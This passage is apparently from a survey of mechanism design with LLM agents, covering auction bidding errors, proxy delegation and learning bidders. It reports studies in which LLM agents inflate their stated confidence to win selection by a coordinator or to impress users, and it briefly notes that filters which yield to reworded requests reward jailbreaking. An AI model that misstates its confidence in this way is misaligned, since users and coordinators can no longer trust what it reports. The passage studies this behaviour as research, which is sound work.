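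GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting switched off, so it didn't work through the problem at length before answering. Some agents still named the mechanism or its best strategy, though the prompt had mentioned neither. They may have remembered that honesty is best under deferred acceptance rather than worked it out. Such memory would not help with an unfamiliar rule.

### Mistakes where lying can't help

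A strategy-proof mechanism is a good place to measure mistakes, because an agent that wants the best result has no reason to lie. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values were random whole numbers from 0 to 49 dollars. They compared sealed bids with an ascending auction, where a bidder only decides whether to stay in at the current price. The table shows how far the average bid or exit price was from the bidder's value:

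| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Both auctions are strategy-proof, but only the ascending one is obviously strategy-proof, a stricter property that Shengwu Li defined in 2017. This property requires that, whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing.

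Suppose a bidder values the item at 30. In the sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of 30 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 40 might win at a price close to zero. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see that 40 is never better. In the ascending auction, leaving at a price of 20 earns nothing, and staying until 30 can't earn less. Once the price reaches 30, staying longer can't earn more than leaving.

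Small mistakes in the sealed-bid auction cost little. If both rivals bid honestly, a bidder who values the item at $30 gains about $3.75 on average by also bidding honestly. Bidding $5 too low reduces this by about 28 cents, but bidding $20 too low reduces it by $2.78. Some models' bids were $10 to $20 away from the honest bid.

The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o applied this habit regardless of the payment rule. It described the plan in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, 68 per cent of second-price auctions and 60 per cent of third-price auctions, and its bids were between 82 and 88 per cent of its value in all three. Even in the first-price auction, its bids were higher than the equilibrium bid, which is two thirds of the value with three bidders.

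Better explanations reduced the errors. The average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 under the standard instructions to $1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay, and to $1.29 when the prompt also described what happens after winning and losing. However, these gains were not statistically significant in a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behaviour made the bids worse.

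Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. On average, the models put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Explaining in the prompt that a rejection only sends the application to the next school reduced this to 0.2 per cent. Asking instead what the other students expected the model to do raised it to 9.1 per cent. Extra strategic reasoning can therefore increase errors when the best strategy is to report preferences truthfully.

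Stronger models made almost no mistakes under the standard auction instructions, with an average error of about three cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when the researchers reworded the same rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many cases, it had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that. Gemini's error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while both GPT models still bid their exact values.

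### Agents with a calculator

If an agent would manipulate a mechanism but can't work out how, giving it a tool that does the calculation should increase manipulation. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Six agents each proposed an answer to a search query and reported their confidence in it. A coordinator selected the two with the highest reported confidence. The agents were small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

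When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they exaggerated enough to cross the selection cutoff 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a payment for accuracy. An agent that overstates its confidence by $d$ loses $\eta d^2$ of this payment on average, where $\eta$ is the weight on accuracy. If being selected is worth $b$, an exaggeration that gets the agent selected pays whenever

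$$b > \eta d^2.$$

For example, with $\eta = 1$, an agent that is 60 per cent confident but needs to report 65 per cent to be selected loses only 0.0025 by exaggerating, so it gains from the lie if selection is worth more than that. Agents just below the cutoff still have a reason to exaggerate, however much weight the designer puts on accuracy.

With the accuracy payment but no calculator, agents crossed the cutoff 52 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, agents crossed the cutoff 75 per cent of the time when they had a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. The two experiments weren't designed to be compared directly, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase is more consistent with agents being unable to work out the best report than with their choosing to be honest.

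Agents with the calculator rarely crossed the cutoff under two truthful payment rules. They did so 2.1 per cent of the time under a rule that deducts the value of being selected, so that only accuracy affects an agent's payoff. The rate was 0.8 per cent under a rule that also charges agents for displacing others, as VCG payments do. The same tool can therefore help an agent exploit a manipulable rule or recognize that honesty is best under a truthful one.

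These truthful rules require the platform to know exactly what selection is worth to an agent. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5 per cent error in the platform's estimate, the first rule selected the right agents in the right order only about 15 per cent of the time, and the second did so 46.5 per cent of the time. An agent that gets some outside benefit from being selected would again have a reason to exaggerate.

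Agents under the manipulable rule failed to choose the most profitable report 22 per cent of the time, even when they could see the list of payoffs. They may have misread the list or preferred a more honest answer. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found a similar shortfall when an agent knew its chance of getting a task right and chose how confident to appear to a user. Where the only equilibrium is to always claim high confidence, the agent did so about 72 per cent of the time when its real chance was low. Finding this lie takes no search, so when the agent was honest, it must have misjudged whether lying would benefit it or been reluctant to lie.

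### A computer search for profitable lies

Designers can also use a program to search for manipulations before participants find them. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a system that assigns university courses. Students get nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and the centre sets course prices so that each student gets the best schedule they can afford and no course is overfilled.

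In theory, the gain from lying disappears as the number of students grows. But the proof holds only when there are many more students than ways to rank all possible schedules. With 50 courses and five per student, there are 2,118,760 schedules to rank, so the proof doesn't apply to a real school.

The researchers' search program starts with a student's honest report and raises or lowers the value of one course at a time. It reruns the whole allocation after each change, keeps the change that helps most, and repeats this until no change helps. Such a search used to be impractical because one allocation could take a day on many powerful servers, which gave the mechanism some accidental protection from manipulation. A new algorithm solved even the largest cases in under an hour on a laptop.

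At two of the three schools tested, the program found almost no profitable lies. At the third, it found a simple one that the researchers had missed in more than a year of work. In a simplified version of the case, Alice most wants independent study, which is free and has unlimited places, but she also wants the last place in a popular computing course. Bob wants that place too. His second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full, so he will overfill it if he doesn't get computing.

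The algorithm can make small changes to budgets to prevent this, and it favours Bob even if Alice has higher priority in a random draw. A fairness rule is supposed to protect her by ensuring that no student prefers the courses of someone with lower priority, but it doesn't apply here because Alice prefers independent study to Bob's computing course. If she falsely ranks computing above independent study, the rule applies and the algorithm can no longer favour Bob when she has higher priority. She risks nothing by doing this, because she gets independent study anyway.

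Budish and colleagues repaired the rule by comparing Alice's schedule with Bob's courses plus any free ones. An honest Alice would rather have computing and independent study than independent study alone, so the rule now protects her without a lie. The table gives the number of students at the third school, out of about 500, for whom the program found a profitable lie:

| Mechanism | Student knows everyone's preferences | Student knows only the general pattern |
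|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 21 | 20 |
| Original fairness rule | 15 | 11 |
| Repaired fairness rule | 1 | 0 |
| Harvard Business School's mechanism | 107 | 117 |

The last row is a check on the search program, since researchers already knew that Harvard's mechanism was manipulable. A version of the new algorithm is now in use, and two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells it. The search covered only simple lies, so a better search might find more that work. Students would need a copy of the software and good information about their classmates to run the search themselves.

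### When some participants have better agents

Manipulable mechanisms reward people who have better agents than others. The example with Ada, Bram and Cleo shows who pays for this under the Boston rule:

| Who reports strategically | Ada | Bram | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lake (third choice) | Park (first) | Hill (first) |
| Only Ada | Hill (second) | Park (first) | Lake (third) |
| Everyone | Hill (second) | Lake (second) | Park (second) |

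If only Ada has a capable agent, it ranks Hill first for her, and she takes Cleo's place there. Cleo falls from her first choice to her third, because Park, her second choice, fills up in the first round of the Boston rule. If Cleo also has a capable agent, it ranks Park first for her, and she takes Bram's place there.

When everyone reports strategically under the Boston rule, the result is the same as under deferred acceptance with honest reports. In this example, the Boston rule gives students better places on average only when nobody manipulates it. Once everyone has a capable agent, a school system loses nothing here by switching to deferred acceptance. Until then, the switch protects people like Cleo, who are without a capable agent.

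A strategy-proof mechanism doesn't remove every difference in ability. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two models in the same strategy-proof auction, with 30 trials each. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The outcome was efficient in every trial, but in general a bidder who bids above their value risks paying too much. (Such tests need careful checking. In an earlier run, Scout seemed less honest because the software had mistaken the numbers in its list of reasons for bids.)

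Financial markets have already had an arms race over another ability, speed. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes how trading firms compete to react first when news makes existing price offers out of date. Each firm has to invest in speed or lose money to faster rivals, and other investors get worse prices as a result. An exchange can remove the advantage of speed by collecting orders over a short interval and treating them as simultaneous.

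When the Taiwan Stock Exchange abandoned such batches for continuous trading in 2020, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. But shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices became more accurate. So Aldridge treats batching as a trade-off, since it reduces the value of speed but delays the effect of news on prices. Strategy-proof rules involve a similar trade-off. Under deferred acceptance, even a better agent cannot gain by lying, but in the example Ada and Cleo cannot make the swap that would give both their first choice. Top trading cycles allows the swap and is still strategy-proof, but it overrides Bram's priority over Ada at Park.

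## Telling one's preferences to an AI proxy

However capable an agent is, it first has to learn what its user wants. An advertiser who tells a bidding program what a click is worth is reporting a type to a proxy, which then acts in the auction. The centre acts as the same kind of proxy in the proof of the revelation principle. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) describes bidding programs and language-model agents as deployed implementations of the revelation principle.

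In the proof of the revelation principle, honesty is optimal because the centre plays each participant's equilibrium strategy. A real proxy plays whatever strategy it has learned or been given by its developers, sometimes within limits set by the platform. Its user may therefore gain by misreporting their preferences to it, even if the mechanism itself is strategy-proof.

### Within-range regret

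Let $\pi(t)$ be the message that the proxy sends when its user reports type $t$, and let $\text{Reach}$ be the set of all messages that some report would produce. Let $U(m,\theta)$ be the expected utility of message $m$ for a user whose real type is $\theta$, with everyone else's behaviour fixed. Dube defines the proxy's within-range regret as

$$W(\theta) = \max_{m \in \text{Reach}} U(m,\theta) - U(\pi(\theta),\theta).$$

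This is the difference between the best message the user could get the proxy to send and the message that an honest report produces. The most a user can gain by misreporting is

$$\max_t U(\pi(t),\theta) - U(\pi(\theta),\theta).$$

The two quantities are equal because choosing a report amounts to choosing a message from $\text{Reach}$. Reporting honestly to a proxy is therefore optimal exactly when the honest report leads to the best message that any report could produce.

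Suppose an item is worth 200 to you, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. In a first-price auction, a bid of $b$ gains you $(200-b)\,b/300$ on average, which is largest at $b = 100$, where it is 33.3. If your proxy bids the value you report, an honest report gains you nothing, so you should report 100. If it bids half the value you report, you should be honest. In a second-price auction, you should be honest with the proxy that bids your reported value, because this gains you 66.7 on average, the most possible. With the proxy that bids half, an honest report gains you only 50, so you should report 400.

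A proxy can have low within-range regret and still be bad. For example, a proxy that always bids 10 has zero within-range regret, because lying to it never changes its bid. Users also need a proxy whose range includes good messages.

### Limits on what a proxy may do

Platforms and developers often restrict proxies, for example by capping their bids. The next table shows two caps on the proxy that bids half the reported value in the first-price auction:

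| Limit | Bid after an honest report | Gain from honesty | Best report | Gain from best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 | 200 | 33.3 |
| At most 40% of the reported value | 80 | 32.0 | 250 | 33.3 |
| At most 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 200 | 21.3 |

You can still bid 100 under the 40 per cent cap if you exaggerate your value by a quarter. The fixed cap gives you no reason to lie, but you lose more than a third of your possible gain.

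Dube proves that this conflict is general. If the user has a single best message among those the unrestricted proxy could send, no limit can have all three of these properties:

- **Binding:** an honest report no longer produces the best message.
- **Truthful:** honesty is still the user's best strategy.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still produces the best message.

If the best message is still available and honesty is optimal, an honest report must produce that message, so the limit isn't binding.

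Dube applies the theorem to safety rules for language models. A filter that blocks the answer to a plain request, but allows the same answer when the user rewords the request, rewards users for misdescribing what they want, which is the incentive behind jailbreaking. A model that instead chooses the best answer from those the rules allow gives users no such incentive, but it makes some answers unavailable. When a rule is meant to prevent harm, making those answers unavailable is its purpose. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard it is to find the wording that works, so a filter might still rely on users' limited ability to search for it.

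### A test on 25 language models

In July 2026 Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding proxies in this first-price auction, for clients with values from 100 to 300. Dube instructed them to maximize the client's expected surplus but, without telling them, reduced the part of each bid above 40 by 60 per cent. For a client with a value of 200, this lowered the best bid from 100 to 64. By reporting a value of 375 instead, the client could get a final bid of about 99 and raise their expected surplus by 4.3.

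With every model, clients could gain by exaggerating. The average gain from the best false report ranged from 2.2 to 5.8, compared with an average of 37.5 from the best possible bids. Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to the highest useful bid of 300, so the gain was 5.79 for each of them. The gain was smaller with some models because they bid less accurately, not because they served honest clients better.

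The result follows arithmetically from the cap and how these models bid. The test therefore shows that current models bid well enough for the theorem to matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of any model's real safety training.

Dube also tried two ways of letting five of the models take the limit into account. One was to offer a menu of four allowed bids, and the other was to disclose the formula for the cap. The table gives the average gain from misreporting:

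| Model | Hidden cap | Menu of allowed bids | Disclosed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 0.00 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.39 | 9.50 |

Four models picked the best bid from the menu, so their clients could be honest. With the formula, only two corrected for the cap properly, and the other three overcorrected. Under a fixed cap of 40, no client of any of the 25 models could gain by lying, but clients lost 16.2 on average.

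A platform could run such tests regularly. Computing within-range regret exactly is #P-hard when there are very many possible reports, but the platform can estimate it from samples. It would have to repeat the estimate as the model changes, since an update can give users a new reason to lie.

### Proxies that learn from past auctions

Many bidding programs learn from repeated auctions. A common method, multiplicative weights, starts by choosing among all possible bids at random. After each auction, it raises the probability of bids that would have done well and lowers that of the others. The program's regret is how much more the best single bid would have earned over the whole period than the program did. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per auction shrinks towards zero.

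Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied two users who each report a value to a regret-minimizing program, which then bids in a long series of auctions for identical items and never bids above that value. In simulations of a second-price auction with reported values of 1 and 0.5, the winner paid only about 0.27, rather than the 0.5 one would expect.

The price is low because the losing program stops learning. The stronger program soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win, and almost never bids lower again. From then on, every bid by the weaker program earns zero, so its earnings give it no basis for choosing one bid over another. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, roughly as they were in the first few auctions, and these bids set the price.

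This gives users a reason to lie. Someone with a value of 0.4 who reports it honestly loses every auction to a rival who reports 0.5. If they report 1 instead, they win nearly every time at an average price of 0.27 and gain about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the person who values it less. An even higher report lowers the price further, because the rival's program has less time to learn. The lie backfires only once the rival's report reaches a little under twice the liar's real value, because the average price then exceeds that value.

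In a first-price auction, the weaker program keeps learning. Suppose its user reported a value of 0.5. If the stronger program bids 0.3, the weaker one can profit by bidding slightly more, so it puts more weight on bids between 0.3 and 0.5. The stronger program then starts to lose and has to raise its bid, until it bids about 0.5 and the weaker program can no longer profit. The user with the higher value therefore wins and pays roughly the other's reported value, as in a second-price auction, and neither user gains by lying to their program.

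A person who bids directly should be honest in a second-price auction and bid below their value in a first-price one. A person who reports to a learning program should be honest only in the first-price auction, which reverses the usual ranking of the two. In Dube's terms, within-range regret depends on both the auction format and how the proxy turns reports into bids.

### How robust the reversal is

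The first-price result covers mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. These algorithms almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best action. Kolumbus and Nisan's proof also assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) shows that bids converge to an equilibrium if at least three bidders share the highest value, but may not if only one has it. The proof therefore needs the assumption in the ordinary case of two bidders with different values, although the simulations supported it.

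Honesty also stops being optimal when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots, the second of which gets half as many clicks. If two users both have a value of 1, one exaggerates as much as possible in equilibrium and the other reports 0.54, according to a formula that Kolumbus and Nisan fitted to their simulations. The auctioneer then gets 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 31 per cent if both users are honest. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both do it, much as in the game of Chicken.

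The second-price result depends on bidders' values staying the same from one auction to the next. When every bidder's value changes each time, a program that usually loses sometimes faces weak rivals and learns which bids are worth making. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) finds that bids converge to the true values in this case.

An auctioneer can also supply the missing feedback. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) prove that in a wide range of truthful auctions without randomness, the loser's bids stay too low if the winner's program learns at least as fast as the loser's. A little randomness solves the problem. For example, the auctioneer could occasionally offer the item to a random bidder at a random price, and sell it if their bid is at least that price. Every bid can then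 affect the outcome, so the programs learn to bid honestly. The auctioneer loses some revenue whenever the item goes to the wrong bidder, but can still earn more than with a second-price auction with a reserve price, the optimal auction when bidders are fully rational.

If learning programs bidding in a second-price auction can pay each other, the auctioneer's revenue may fall to zero, according to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024). Advertisers often report a budget or a target cost per sale instead of a value. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) finds that neither first-price nor second-price auctions guarantee honest reports in general, but both can do so for two advertisers who value the same opportunities in similar ways.

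### A seller who exploits a learning buyer

A seller who knows how a buyer's program learns can exploit it by changing the auction rules over time. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with one buyer, whose value in each round has a 50% chance of being 1/4, a 25% chance of being 1/2, and a 25% chance of being 1. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

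Suppose the seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which never wins, or 1, which always does. For the first 600 rounds a winning bid costs nothing, and for the last 600 it costs 1. The buyer's program is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value:

| Value | Gain per win in the first half | Loss per win in the second half | When it stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
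| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | At the very end |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | After round 800 |

With a value of 1/2, the program keeps overpaying for 600 rounds because its record still shows a profit from the free items. The seller earns 400 instead of 300, with 200 coming from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and 200 from the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time.

The seller can offer more bids and time the free and expensive periods for each so that the buyer buys in every round but gains almost nothing. Revenue then approaches 600, the full value of the items to the buyer. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is, or to react to the buyer's bids. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers.

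The program's guarantee holds throughout. With a value of 1/2, it finishes with a total of zero, which is no worse than never buying. But it would have done better to stop after round 800, as it did with a value of 1/4.

A buyer who never bids above their value is safer, but the seller can still exploit them by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400. A program bidding for a buyer whose value is 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid has the better record over past rounds. The seller earns 350.

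### Algorithms that resist

Braverman and colleagues' remedy is to have the program also compare its earnings with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. With a value of 1/2, it would then find that its strategy for a value of 1/4 was earning more, and stop buying. A program that never does worse than it would have by acting as if its value were lower satisfies, on average, the same conditions as a participant in a truthful auction who has no reason to report a lower value. The seller therefore can't earn more than the best fixed price would bring, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over time.

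*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains a similar protection, called no swap regret, for games in which the players' payoffs are known. For each action, the program checks whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where it chose that action. Past profits from one action then can't offset current losses from another. In the long run, an opponent facing such a program gains nothing by changing strategy over time. However, the program learns more slowly. With 100 possible actions, the standard guarantee takes about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

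In auctions, a simpler change is enough. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) has the program learn how often to make each bid and always assign higher bids to higher values. If all bidders do this, any no-regret algorithm limits the seller to the revenue of the best truthful auction, plus an amount that is negligible over time. This holds even if the seller changes the auction in every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. The change makes multiplicative weights safe, although the seller can exploit its usual form. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes another simple algorithm for bidders with limited budgets that resists manipulation by a rival bidder.

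Computational hardness gives an unprotected program little security. Zhao reports that finding a nearly optimal way to manipulate multiplicative weights is NP-hard in general games, but the seller in Braverman and colleagues' model can follow a published strategy.

Computational hardness can even hinder protection against manipulation when several programs face the same opponent, such as sellers' programs on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each seller's program has no swap regret. The paper presents programs that prevent this, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no fast general method for doing so is known. It also proves that this difficulty is unavoidable in general games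 if the programs must also have no regret. Sellers could avoid the problem by sharing a secret source of randomness and acting as a single player, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they may share.
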